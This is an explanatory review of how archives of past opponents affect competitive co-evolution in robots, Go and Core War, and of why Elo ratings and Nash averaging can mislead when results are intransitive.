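Lubberts and Miikkulainen used fitness sharing, shared sampling and a hall of fame (an archive of past opponents) to evolve neural networks that played Go on a small board. With all three techniques, the networks took an average of 7 generations to beat gnugo, an existing Go program. They took 12 without the hall of fame, 20 without shared sampling and 29 without fitness sharing. The hall of fame therefore helped, but less than the other two. Gnugo is a weak opponent on such small boards, and the time needed to beat it doesn't show whether the archive prevented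 forgetting later in the run.

### Training material or test?

An archive can also serve purely as a test, as in the generation tables described earlier, which use stored opponents only after the run has finished. If selection also uses the archive, the scores against past opponents in such a table are training scores, which should rise if the method works at all.

The archive can still reveal forgetting, because pursuers that can no longer catch an archived evader have lost an ability, whether or not they trained against it. Catching archived evaders is weaker evidence of progress, since selection may only have found a way to beat those particular evaders. Opponents from later generations are a better test, though they still come from the same run.

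As the archive grows, current opponents also carry less weight. Suppose each individual meets ten opponents drawn at random from all previous generations. By generation 100, on average one of the ten comes from the last ten generations, and about a third of the time none does. Nolfi and Floreano expected this to weaken the arms race, because a population that rarely meets its opponents' latest tactics gains little from countering them.

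### Robots trained with and without an archive

Nolfi and Floreano tested the archive on the wheeled robots whose tactics had cycled. Each robot now faced ten opponents drawn at random from all previous generations, instead of the best opponents of the last ten generations. They kept everything else the same and again ran the experiment ten times.

With an archive, average scores in the master tournament rose throughout the run and ended near the maximum, whereas they had been flat without one. The robots used the same kinds of tactics as before, but refined them over many generations instead of switching. Progress was still uneven. Even in the best run, the prey went through two periods when they lost to most of the predators from a few generations earlier.

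Nolfi and Floreano then matched the best robots from the archive runs against the best from the original runs. The archive-trained robots tended to do better, but by less than the master tournament had suggested, and the results varied a lot between runs. Their advantage in the master tournament came partly from having practised against opponents from throughout their own history, which the original robots had not done.

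The result changed when the prey had a camera. The archive again raised scores in the master tournament, especially for the prey, but matches between the two groups mostly favoured the robots trained without it:

| Robots tested | Opponents they beat more often | Who looks stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Predators trained without an archive | Prey trained with one | Prey trained without an archive |
| Prey trained without an archive | Predators trained with one | Predators trained without an archive |
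| Prey trained with an archive | Predators trained with one | Predators trained without an archive |
| Predators trained with an archive | Prey trained without one | Prey trained with an archive |

In both comparisons of the predators, those trained without an archive did better. In the two comparisons of the prey, which group did better depended on which predators chased them. Results again varied widely between runs, so this is evidence that an archive doesn't always help, but not that it is generally harmful.

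Simione and Nolfi later cited this experiment as showing that robots trained with an archive were less effective than those trained without one, but this is true only of the version with the camera. They suggest that an archive can fill up with similar opponents, and that robots then become too specialised in beating them. Miconi and Channon conclude that progress in the archive runs was clearer but "more limited in scope". Nolfi and Floreano's own explanation is that an archive helps when a population would otherwise cycle, but helps less when an arms race is already under way, and may slow it down.

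Nolfi and Floreano also question whether cycling is always a failure. Training against an archive favors strategies that work against all past opponents, but in some games no such strategy exists. In rock-paper-scissors, if the archive contains equal numbers of always-rock, always-paper and always-scissors players, every strategy scores zero against it on average, so selection can't favor any of them. A population that answers each current opponent with the right move will cycle, but they argue that this may be the best it can do.

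### Discarding changes that help only against current opponents

An archive adds old opponents to the training set. Simione and Nolfi designed their *Generalist algorithm* to prevent over-specialisation without one. It keeps 80 individuals on each side. Ten of them evolve for 100 generations against ten opponents, chosen to be strong and to differ in which individuals can beat them. The ten evolved individuals then face all 80 opponents, including the 70 they did not train against. The program ranks them together with the original 80 and keeps the best 80 of the 90.

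Suppose an evolved pursuer's catch rate is 0.1 higher than its parent's against the ten evaders used in training, but 0.05 lower against the other 70. Training against the ten would favour the change, but the pursuer's average catch rate over all 80 is about 0.03 lower, so it ranks below its parent. Machine-learning researchers similarly use a *validation set* to reject changes that improve results only on the training examples.

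Simione and Nolfi ran the Generalist method five times on simulated predator and prey robots, for 150,000 generations each. At the end, the predators scored about 0.25 against contemporary prey and about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000. In a control version, every robot trained against all 80 current opponents, with no separate check. The control robots showed no significant progress, even against their own ancestors, though five runs are too few to rule out a small gain. The Generalist robots also did significantly better against opponents from the control runs than against opponents from their own method. This is better evidence of general strength than their record against their ancestors.

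The 70 extra opponents are not an independent test. The program uses them to decide which robots survive, so over many rounds the population adapts to them too. They also come from the same run and can share its weaknesses.

### Four methods compared

In *Global Progress in Competitive Co-evolution*, Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025) compared the Generalist algorithm with three methods that use archives. They ran each method ten times on predator and prey robots. Each run lasted 75 billion simulated time steps, or at least 75 million chases, since a chase lasts at most 1,000 steps. In all four methods, the program makes 40 slightly altered copies of a parent robot, tests each against ten opponents, and uses the results to estimate which changes to the parent would raise its score.

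- *Archive* is the ordinary hall of fame. The best robot of every generation goes into the archive, and the ten opponents are a random sample of it.
- *MaxSolve\** limits the archive to 25,000 robots. When the archive is full, the program removes a robot that does no better than some other archived robot against opponents from any of ten periods of the run. The method is a variation on De Jong's MaxSolve algorithm of 2005, which removes duplicates and weaker members but assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Predators and prey do not meet that assumption.
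- *Archive\** has ten populations on each side that evolve separately but add their best robots to a shared archive. The archive should therefore contain more varied opponents.
- *Generalist* works much as in Simione and Nolfi's study, but the check against all 80 opponents takes place every 20 generations. It keeps no archive.

To compare the results, Nolfi and Pagliuca took the best predator and the best prey from the end of each run and had each of the 40 predators chase each of the 40 prey. A predator scores more the sooner it touches the prey, and the prey's score is one minus the predator's.

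| Method | Predators' mean score | Prey's mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Archive | 0.282 | 0.511 |
| MaxSolve\* | 0.335 | 0.552 |
| Archive\* | 0.415 | 0.613 |
| Generalist | 0.572 | 0.720 |

The Generalist robots did significantly better than those from every other method, and the Archive\* robots did significantly better than the Archive robots. The paper's conclusion also ranks Archive\* above MaxSolve\*, but the direct comparisons between those two did not reach the paper's threshold for significance. The scores are relative to this group of 40 opponents. If Nolfi and Pagliuca had added a fifth, better method, the means of the other four would have fallen without any change in the robots.

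The comparison of Archive and Archive\* is the most informative about archives, because the two methods are otherwise very similar. Archive\* divided the same total number of steps among ten populations, so each got only about a tenth of the training, yet the resulting robots were better. This supports the view that an archive needs variety, and that one population's history may not provide enough.

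The Generalist's victory is harder to interpret. It keeps 80 parents on each side, compared with one for Archive and MaxSolve\* and ten for Archive\*, so its advantage might come partly from the larger population. It also has a kind of memory, even without an archive, because a parent stays in the population until a better one replaces it. The experiment didn't include robots trained only against current opponents, so it doesn't show whether the three archives improved on that. Nolfi is an author of all three robot studies, and the 2025 paper leaves tests in other competitive settings to future research.

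The paper is inconsistent about whether the three archive methods achieved global progress. The abstract first says that all four methods did in the long term, then calls the Generalist the only one "capable of producing global progress during evolution". The conclusion says that all four did, but that only the Generalist's robots improved in every period of the run. The results fit the conclusion better. In the generation tables, robots trained with the archive methods sometimes got worse, though they improved more often. For example, robots from the end of the Archive and MaxSolve\* runs did steadily better against older opponents only over the last four of the ten periods, although training was supposed to include opponents from the whole history.

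Even the conclusion is slightly stronger than the evidence supports. The tables measure progress over time only against past and future opponents from the same run. The matches between methods use opponents from other runs, but only the champions from the end of each run. They show which method's robots ended up better, not whether each method's robots kept improving against unfamiliar opponents.

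The winning method also left weaknesses. One of its champion predators was good in general, but a champion prey could fool it by moving back and forth, which made the predator spin on the spot.

New random opponents would avoid the problem of an archive that is too uniform, but they never get stronger. Simione and Nolfi report that players of the board game Othello trained against such opponents did much worse than players trained with a variation of MaxSolve.

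### Fewer cycles and greater generality in Core War

*Digital Red Queen* starts each run with one human-written program for the game Core War, in which programs try to crash one another. In each round, a language model repeatedly rewrites candidate programs, and the search keeps those that survive longest and outlast their opponents. The best one becomes the champion and joins the list of past champions, whose code never changes. The *history length*, K, is the number of previous champions that a new program must fight. At K = 1 it fights only the latest, and at K = 10 it fights up to ten.

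The results at each history length come from 96 runs, each with a different starting program. The champions then play one-on-one against 317 human-written programs, and the paper defines a champion's *generality* as the share it beats or draws with. In an earlier experiment with 294 human-written programs, the search produced a specialist against each one by training against that single fixed opponent. Together, the specialists could beat or draw with 96.3% of the human-written programs, but a single specialist could do so with only 27.9% on average.

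The paper counts a cycle whenever one champion beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first. Increasing the history length K from one to ten reduced the number of cycles by 77%. Training selects for much of this reduction. If every new champion beat all the earlier ones, there could be no cycles, because the newest of any three would beat the other two. At K = 1, a champion only has to do well against its immediate predecessor, so it can easily lose to an older one. The cycle count therefore measures how champions perform against opponents from their own run, and at K = 10 they trained against many of those opponents.

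Generality rose over the rounds at every history length, including K = 1. A run can therefore contain many cycles and still produce programs that do better against outside opponents. Funes and Pujals similarly found that intransitivity need not stop progress. The fall in cycles is not evidence of greater generality, which had to be tested separately.

Something other than the archive of opponents could explain the rise in generality. At every history length, the search in each round starts with all previous champions among its candidates, so even a run at K = 1 keeps its past champions as possible ancestors, though not as opponents. Keeping possible ancestors is the first of Rosin and Belew's two reasons for saving individuals. Later champions also have more rounds of search behind them, which may account for part of their advantage.

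The test also depends on whether the 317 programs were new to the champions. *Digital Red Queen* calls them "unseen" but doesn't say that the 96 starting programs were left out. Any direct overlap would have little effect on the scores. Each run starts from only one human-written program, so a champion's run could have included at most one of the 317, which can change its generality by no more than 0.3 percentage points. In the K = 1 runs, the human-written program is an opponent only in the first round, and generality kept rising afterwards, which is further evidence that overlap doesn't explain the trend.

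## When does a single rating such as Elo fail?

A long training run leaves hundreds of saved versions, and a full table of their results against one another is hard to read. Developers often reduce the table to one number per player, usually an *Elo rating*. Arpad Elo devised the system for chess players, and people now also use it for Go programs and language models. A rating curve that climbs during training can reflect progress, but it also depends on which other players are in the pool and on an assumption about how results fit together that many games violate.

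### How the rating works

If players i and j have ratings Ri and Rj, the expected score of i against j is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(Ri − Rj)/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Players with equal ratings expect 0.5 each. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, or an expected score of 0.91. After each game, the rating changes by

new Ri = Ri + K·(S − E)

where S is the actual result and K is a constant that limits how far one game can move a rating. The other player's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. As Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues note in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018), setting K to 16 or 32 gives Elo's own version. With K = 32, a player who is 400 points ahead gains only 3 points by winning but loses 29 by losing.

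Updating ratings after every game suits people, whose skill changes, but the results can depend on the order of the games. *SciArena* (2025), a platform that compares language models on questions about scientific literature, therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, which fits one set of ratings to all the games at once. This model uses the same formula as Elo and assumes that no player changes during the period, which is true of a saved version of a program.

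Both methods assume that one number per player is enough and that differences between ratings add up. If A is a 10 to 1 favorite over B, and B is a 10 to 1 favorite over C, then A must be a 100 to 1 favorite over C. The formula treats every contest like that of the weevil and the camellia, where only the difference between two traits matters.

The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so the scale has no natural zero. *ArtifactArena* (2026), which rates AI-built artifacts through competition, sets the mean at 1000, while *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) uses 1500 as its base. If every player in a pool improves by the same amount, no rating moves, which is the Red Queen effect again. A rating can also rise without the player improving. Suppose two players have ratings of 1100 and 900, and a beginner joins who rates 600 points below the weaker one. Keeping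 the mean at 1000 adds 233 points to every rating, which puts the original players at 1333 and 1133 and the beginner at 533.

*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a continuing competition between language models in ten games. It ties the rating scale to the average of a group of unchanging baseline models, so new entrants can't shift everyone else's rating. This fixes the scale's zero point, but it doesn't help if differences in strength between models aren't additive.

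### Rock-paper-scissors with a second rock

Suppose one player always chooses rock, one always paper and one always scissors, and each pair plays equally often. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that the fitted Elo ratings are the ones that make each player's total expected score equal its total actual score. Here, each player always beats one opponent and always loses to the other, so it averages 0.5 points per game. Equal ratings give the same expected average, so they are the fitted ratings. Elo therefore gives each player a 50% chance in every game, although every result is certain.

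Now add a second player that always chooses rock. Each pair again plays equally often, and the two rocks tie with each other. Over one game against each opponent, paper scores 2 out of 3, each rock scores 1.5 and scissors scores 1. If both rocks have a rating of 0, the other two ratings must be x and −x by symmetry. Writing u for 10^(x/400), paper's expected total must satisfy

2u/(1 + u) + u²/(1 + u²) = 2

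which simplifies to u³ − u² = 2. The solution is u ≈ 1.696, so x ≈ 92. Paper is now 92 points above rock and scissors is 92 below, though no player has changed. The formula gives paper a 74% chance against scissors, to which it always loses.

More copies make the error worse:

| Copies of rock | Paper's rating | Scissors' rating | Predicted chance that paper beats scissors | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
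| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | +92 | −92 | 74% | 0% |
| 5 | +252 | −252 | 95% | 0% |
| 10 | +384 | −384 | 99% | 0% |

A pool of a system's own past versions can easily look like the last row, because versions saved a few updates apart often play almost alike. Suppose a run plays rock for ten saved versions, then switches to paper and then to scissors. If the developer rates all twelve versions together, the rating curve stays flat, jumps by 384 points and then drops by 768. The run has only gone around a cycle, but the curve looks like a breakthrough followed by a collapse. The ratings summarise the results correctly, since paper won most of its games and scissors lost most of its games. But the pool contains ten rocks only because the run stayed on rock for a while. If the developer had saved versions half as often during that time, the jump would have been 252 points.

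Balduzzi and colleagues warn that an agent can raise its rating by beating many copies of the same opponent, which can also distort training when ratings decide which agents survive.

### Who plays whom

An uneven schedule has the same effect as extra copies. With one rock, one paper and one scissors, the gap of 92 points on either side of rock appears if paper and scissors each play rock twice as often as they play each other. In *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) prove that any fixed schedule connecting all the players leads to exactly one set of final ratings. They also prove that if no set of ratings can reproduce the true results, at least two schedules lead to different final ratings.

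Their proof uses schedules in which some pairs never meet. Suppose the usual winner of each matchup in rock-paper-scissors wins with odds of 10 to 1. If scissors plays both of the others but rock and paper never meet, rock ends up 400 points above scissors and 800 above paper. If paper plays both of the others but rock and scissors never meet, scissors ends up 400 above paper and 800 above rock. Rock drops from first to last when the schedule changes, even though the ratings fit all the games played under each schedule.

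The choice of opponents can change a model's rating considerably. *CHSM8* (2026) first rated each chess model by its score against a single opponent, the engine Stockfish limited to a strength of 2000, and then fitted ratings to all 64,746 games. In the second set of ratings, the paper's own models rose by about 115 points, and several models that had done well against the limited engine fell. The other groups' models never played one another, so Stockfish and the paper's own models were the only links between them. *CHSM8* acknowledges that one number per model can't represent the remaining intransitivity, and therefore treats the ranking as more reliable than the exact ratings.

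### Separating skill from cycles

Balduzzi and colleagues split a table of results into the part that ratings can explain and the remainder. They first convert each win probability p to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which can be expressed in Elo points. A player's rating is its average log-odds against everyone in the pool, counting 0 against itself. The differences between these ratings form the *transitive part* of the table, and the rest is the *cyclic part*.

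Suppose that A's results against B correspond to a lead of 300 points, B's results against C do too, and A and C are even. The averages are 100 for A, 0 for B and −100 for C, and the table splits as follows:

| Pairing | Lead in the results | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 300 | 100 | 200 |
| B over C | 300 | 100 | 200 |
| C over A | 0 | −200 | 200 |

The cyclic part is a game of rock-paper-scissors in which each player leads the next by 200. Elo ratings can reproduce a table exactly only if the cyclic part is zero. This means that for any three players, the leads of A over B, B over C and C over A must add up to zero, but here they add up to 600.

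To predict games with cycles, Balduzzi and colleagues add terms for the cyclic part. In the simplest version of their *multidimensional Elo*, each player has a rating r and two further numbers, a and b. The log-odds of i against j are then

ri − rj + (ai·bj − bi·aj)

The term in brackets changes sign when the players swap places, so one player's gain is the other's loss. If three players' (a, b) coordinates are evenly spaced around a circle, each player has the same advantage over the next player around it, as in rock-paper-scissors.

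They tested this on eight Go programs, seven of them versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo. Three of the eight form a cycle. One AlphaGo version used a network that evaluates positions, another used a network that proposes moves, and the third program was Zen:

| Pairing | Actual win rate | Elo's prediction | Prediction with cyclic terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position version against move version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
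| Move version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against position version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo gets the favourite wrong in two of the three pairings, while the extended rating gets all three right. But the extended rating uses three numbers per player instead of one, so it should fit a small table better. Its close fit is therefore only weak evidence that it would predict new games better.

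The extra numbers also don't solve the problem of copies, because r is still an average over the pool. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example like rock-paper-scissors in which the favourite wins 99% of the time. Adding a second copy of one player raises the average of the player that beats it by the equivalent of 200 Elo points. To avoid this, they propose scoring players against an equilibrium mixture. The numbers a and b help predict who beats whom, but a change in them is a change of style and doesn't show whether a player has improved.

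### Where cycles occur

A single rating is more doubtful at skill levels where cycles, in which strategies beat one another in a loop, are more common. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue that, in games people enjoy playing, these cycles are most common at middling levels. They describe a shape in which height represents a strategy's strength and the width at each height shows how many strategies beat one another in cycles. They expect this shape to be narrow at the bottom, wide in the middle and narrow again at the top, because there are few ways to lose to everyone or to play nearly perfectly, but many ways to be mediocre.

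"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that cycles among strategies of middling skill can be extremely long. Suppose that each player can send the other n bits of information through its moves before either a win or a loss becomes impossible. Each of 2^n strategies could then identify itself through its opening moves, and both players could play toward a result agreed in advance for that pairing. This allows any pattern of wins and losses, including a cycle through all 2^n strategies. In Go, n is at least 1,000. Nobody would play like this, so the proof doesn't show that training will run into such cycles.

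Czarnecki and colleagues looked for evidence on more ordinary play by sampling about 1,000 programs for each of eight small board games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on a 3×3 board. The programs searched to different depths, and some tried to lose. To sort them into layers, the researchers found the equilibrium mixture of all the programs, put the programs in that mixture into the top layer, and repeated the process on the rest. The middle layers were the largest, as expected. A ninth data set, of 900 agents from the training of the StarCraft II program AlphaStar, had a similar shape. In Blotto, however, a game that theorists invented for study, the layers kept growing towards the top.

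The shape partly reflects the choice of programs. For the board games, it is narrow at the bottom largely because the sample includes programs designed to lose. Czarnecki and colleagues say that the AlphaStar data describe AlphaStar's training more than StarCraft II. AlphaStar's early agents resemble programs designed to lose because all the later agents trained to beat them. On tiny boards, deep search comes close to perfect play, which may make the top narrower than it would be in full-sized Go.

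If the pattern holds in general, ratings should be most misleading for systems of medium strength and become more reliable as players improve. But a cycle can also include both top players and much weaker ones. KataGo beats ordinary amateurs, amateurs beat the ring-building adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. The spinning-top experiments can't show how rare such cycles are, because programs that differ only in search depth and random choices probably wouldn't include a player like that adversary.

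### Rankings without cycles can still go wrong

Elo ratings can fail even if there are no cycles at all. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, point out that the formula requires leads to add up, which is a stronger condition than A beating C whenever A beats B and B beats C. They describe a family of three-player games in which player 1 narrowly beats both of the others, while player 2 beats player 3 easily. For example:

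| Player | Wins against 1 | Wins against 2 | Wins against 3 | Average | Fitted Elo, with player 1 at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 55% | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| 2 | 45% | – | 95% | 70% | +77 |
| 3 | 45% | 5% | – | 25% | −155 |

Player 1 beats every other player more often than not, but player 2 has the higher rating. The formula gives player 2 a 61% chance of beating player 1, when it actually wins only 45% of the time. Bertrand and colleagues call this a failure to rank the players correctly. The prediction is certainly wrong, but whether the ranking is wrong depends on what "better" means, since player 2 has the higher average.

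Their alternative gives each player a strength and a *consistency*. The difference in strength decides who is the favourite. Multiplying it by both players' consistencies gives the log-odds of winning. A consistent player reliably beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones, while an inconsistent player's games are all close to even. Player 1 in the table would be the strongest but very inconsistent. Bertrand and colleagues hid 20% of the results in tables from a range of games and found that their method usually predicted the hidden results better than Elo. The gain was largest in games with strong cycles, such as Blotto.

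Bertrand and colleagues also analysed 4.7 million chess games between strong players on the website Lichess and 1.7 million StarCraft games. When they included only pairs of players who had met more than 80 times, the method found no cycle in its main component for chess. The result for StarCraft was less clear, even for pairs with more than 200 games, though they consider both games transitive. These results fit the spinning top, but elite players are near its narrow end, so their games provide little evidence about cycles at middling skill.

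### The case for Elo

The strongest defence of Elo comes from researchers who tested its assumptions and found them false. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, examined eight data sets, including chess, tennis, Go and votes on language models, and rejected the Bradley-Terry model for every one. They then compared how well different ratings predicted the next game. The table gives the average prediction error for four of the data sets, where lower is better and guessing 50% every time gives 0.693:

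| Data set | Games per player | Elo | With cyclic terms | A separate win rate for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | 53 | 0.624 | 0.637 | 0.682 |
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.571 | 0.583 | 0.675 |
| Language models | 23,157 | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.662 |
| Hearthstone decks | 4,626 | 0.690 | 0.685 | 0.685 |

Tang and colleagues explain this by splitting the error into two parts. One part remains even with the best possible ratings, because the game doesn't fit the formula. The other comes from estimating the ratings from the games played so far. A simple rating has more of the first kind of error but less of the second. With 1,000 players, Elo requires estimating 1,000 numbers, while a full table has 499,500 pairs, most of which may never play each other. Elo therefore does well when each player has few games and cycles are weak, but richer ratings do better when data are plentiful and cycles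 matter, as with the decks of cards in Hearthstone.

This defence is weaker for a training run than for a tennis tour. A developer has a limited number of saved versions and can make them play as many games as computing time allows, so the developer has less need to guess the results of missing pairings. Predicting games well is also a different task from ranking players. Tang and colleagues show that if all pairs meet equally often, Elo's long-run ranking matches the ranking by average win rate. With an arbitrary schedule, the Elo ranking can be wrong even if, for any two players, the better one does at least as well as the other against every opponent.

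### Ratings of language models

The votes on language models come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers. Even with more than 23,000 votes per model, the richer ratings did no better than Elo. This suggests that cycles among these models are weak, at least when all kinds of questions are pooled.

A change in the voters could also threaten these ratings. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of voters who chose "both are bad" rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. Voters had become harder to please, but when they did pick a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024.

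Comparisons between models therefore showed progress that did not appear in voters' absolute judgments. Chen and colleagues estimate that an average model from August 2024 would score about 78% against one from May 2023, equivalent to a lead of about 220 Elo points. Over the same period, the share of "both are bad" votes across the whole site rose only from 19.4% to 20.6%.

Pickier voters can still affect ratings if a leaderboard counts "both are bad" as half a win for each model. In 14 pairs of models that voters judged often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. If the stronger model in a pair won 70% of the remaining votes in both years, that rise alone would shrink its lead from 122 points to 110.

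Plomecka and colleagues use ratings to schedule games as well as to rank models. Their program schedules fewer games for a pair once the fitted ratings indicate with enough confidence which model is stronger, and this reduced the number of games by about 62%. But each rating depends on games against all opponents. If a strong model has a particular weakness against one low-rated rival, its good results against other models could still make it look clearly stronger than that rival, and the program would then schedule fewer of the games that could reveal the weakness.

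## What does Nash averaging add, and can it show progress over time?

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed *Nash averaging* to stop copies of a player from distorting ratings, as they do with Elo. It scores each player against an equilibrium mixture of opponents from the pool instead of the whole pool, so copies and weak players have no effect on anyone else's score. However, the best score in a pool is always zero, no matter how good the players are, which is a serious drawback for anyone following a training run.

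### Scoring players against an equilibrium mixture

Nash averaging takes four steps:

1. Convert each win rate to log-odds and put the results in a table A. The table is *antisymmetric*, meaning that i's entry against j is minus j's entry against i. Each player has 0 against itself.
2. Treat the table as a game between two managers. Each manager picks a player, or a mixture of players with set probabilities, and wants the log-odds of winning to be as high as possible.
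3. Find a mixture that no choice can beat on average. If there are several, take the one with the greatest *entropy*, which spreads the probability as evenly as possible. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that there is exactly one.
4. Score each player by its average log-odds against that mixture. If the mixture gives player j the probability pj, player i's score is the sum of pj·Aij over all j.

Suppose a pool contains two copies of rock, one paper and one scissors, and the usual winner of each pairing wins 99% of the time. The log-odds are then 4.6 for the winner and −4.6 for the loser:

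| Player | Against rock 1 | Against rock 2 | Against paper | Against scissors | Plain average | Share of the mixture | Nash average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock 1 | 0 | 0 | −4.6 | 4.6 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Rock 2 | 0 | 0 | −4.6 | 4.6 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Paper | 4.6 | 4.6 | 0 | −4.6 | 1.15 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Scissors | −4.6 | −4.6 | 4.6 | 0 | −1.15 | 1/3 | 0 |

With only one rock, each player would have a third of the mixture and a score of 0. Adding a second rock splits the first one's share equally between them and leaves every score unchanged. Ten rocks would get 1/30 each. The ten saved versions of rock in the earlier run would therefore all score 0, whereas their Elo ratings jumped and then collapsed.

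Weak players have no influence either. If a beginner joins and loses 90% of its games against each of the others, it gets no share of the mixture and a score of −2.2, and the others stay at 0. If one player beats each of the others more often than not, it makes up the whole mixture. Everyone else's score is then their log-odds of beating that player.

### Agents against tasks

The method also works for programs tested on a set of tasks. One manager picks agents to make the score high and the other picks tasks to make it low. An agent's Nash average is its average score on the equilibrium mixture of tasks. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example with three agents in which the fourth task, 3b, is a minor variant of the third. The last column adds the Nash averages:

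| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 3b | Average without 3b | Average with 3b | Nash average, with or without 3b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89 | 93 | 76 | 77 | 86.0 | 83.8 | 85.06 |
| B | 85 | 85 | 85 | 84 | 85.0 | 84.8 | 85.00 |
| C | 79 | 74 | 99 | 98 | 84.0 | 87.5 | 85.06 |

Adding the variant moves agent A from first to last in the ranking by plain average, and agent C from last to first. The equilibrium mixture puts 70% of its weight on task 1 and 30% on task 3 both before and after the addition, so the Nash averages don't change. However, it puts no weight on task 2, so A's best result and C's worst don't affect the Nash averages.

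Balduzzi and colleagues used this version to re-rank 20 agents on 54 Atari games, using results from papers published between 2016 and 2018. They rescaled each game's scores to run from 0 to 1 because the games award points very differently. A human player tied for first place with the best programs. Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that programs had seemed better than humans because the collection was biased towards games that suited them. But all agents in an equilibrium mixture have the same score, and a player can earn a place in it by being much better than the rest at a few games. The tie is therefore good evidence that the programs still had weak spots in 2018, but not that a human was as good as they were on most games.

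### Why the best score can't rise

Any mixture of players averages 0 against itself, because every win for one copy is a loss for the other. No player can average more than 0 against the equilibrium mixture, because a manager would otherwise choose that player instead. Since the players in the mixture average 0 overall and none is above 0, each scores exactly 0.

If a developer rates each generation separately, the best score is therefore 0 in both generation 1 and generation 200, whether or not the players have improved. Rating all the generations together keeps the top score at 0 but lets earlier players fall below it. That fall isn't reliable evidence of progress, because later players can reverse it. If a run produces rock, then paper, then scissors, rock's score starts at 0, falls to −4.6 when paper joins the pool, and returns to 0 when scissors joins. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues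 (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, warn that any player that appears to be dominated may belong to a cycle whose other members aren't all in the pool yet.

With agents and tasks, the best score is the value of the game and need not be 0. If the tasks and the scale stay fixed, it can rise when agents improve. If either changes, the score can move for other reasons. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, applied Nash averaging to eight programs on 54 Atari games and got a best score of 0.389. When they added a human and a random player to the same eight programs, it rose to 0.425. Adding agents can raise the value by widening the choice, and it can also change the highest and lowest scores used for rescaling.

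### Comparing one population with another

Balduzzi and colleagues' 2019 remedy is to let the two managers choose from different populations. One picks from population P and the other from population Q. The *relative population performance* of P over Q is the value of this game:

v(P, Q) = max over mixtures p of P, min over mixtures q of Q, of the average of φ(x, y)

Here φ(x, y) is how well player x does against player y, for example x's win rate minus 0.5. A positive value means the first manager has an advantage even if the second chooses as well as possible.

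Suppose that an old population and a new one each contain a rock, a paper and a scissors player, which form a perfect cycle within their own population. The new players are stronger, so each of them beats every old player more often than not:

| New player's win rate | Against old rock | Against old paper | Against old scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| New rock | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| New paper | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
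| New scissors | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

If a developer rates the two populations separately, each of the six players has a Nash average of 0. In the game between the populations, both managers do best by picking each of their players a third of the time. The new population then wins 0.7 of its games, so its relative population performance is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2.

When the outcome depends only on the difference between the players' ratings, the measure compares the best player in each population. The result doesn't depend on which equilibrium one finds, because all equilibria have the same value. Measurement errors have a limited effect. If every win rate in the table is accurate to within 0.01, the result is too.

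But beating the previous population doesn't guarantee lasting progress. Suppose a run keeps two players at a time, starting with rock and paper, then moving to paper and scissors, then to scissors and rock, and finally back to rock and paper. The manager of each new population can expect to score 2/3 against the one before, counting draws as half a win. In the first step, for example, the new manager would pick paper two-thirds of the time and scissors otherwise. The relative population performance is +0.17 at every step, even though the last population is the same as the first. A table comparing every pair of populations would show this, because the cell for the last against the first would be 0.

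Keeping old players prevents such a loop. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that a population containing all the players of another does at least as well against any third population. So a run that never discards a player can't get a negative result against its own past. But the measure applies to the whole collection, and the newest player may still be worse than its predecessors. Someone who will use only that player needs to test it separately.

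The measure can also miss real improvements. Balduzzi and colleagues describe several rock-paper-scissors populations that differ in how reliably the winner wins. Any two of them have a relative performance of 0, because both managers can break even by mixing all three moves. But against an opponent that always plays rock, the paper player from the more reliable population wins more often.

In the 2019 experiments, researchers used the measure to compare four training methods on Blotto and a related game called Lotto. Self-play trains each player against the latest one. Two other methods train against an equilibrium mixture of all players so far, or against all of them equally. In the fourth, each player in the equilibrium mixture trains only against opponents that it beats or ties with, which should encourage specialists. The fourth method did best and self-play did worst. But part of self-play's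 disadvantage came from being represented only by its final player, while the other methods had whole populations. When the researchers kept all of self-play's players, it was still the worst in Lotto, though by a smaller margin, and in Blotto it slightly outperformed the two methods that train against a mixture of all players.

### Objections to equilibrium scores

All players in the mixture tie, even if most people would consider one of them much better. In the cycle of KataGo, an ordinary amateur and the ring-building adversary, all three get a share of the mixture, so the amateur and KataGo both score 0. Players outside the mixture can also tie for no good reason. In the earlier example by Bertrand and colleagues, player 1 narrowly beats both of the others, so it makes up the whole mixture. Players 2 and 3 both score −0.2, although player 2 almost always beats player 3.

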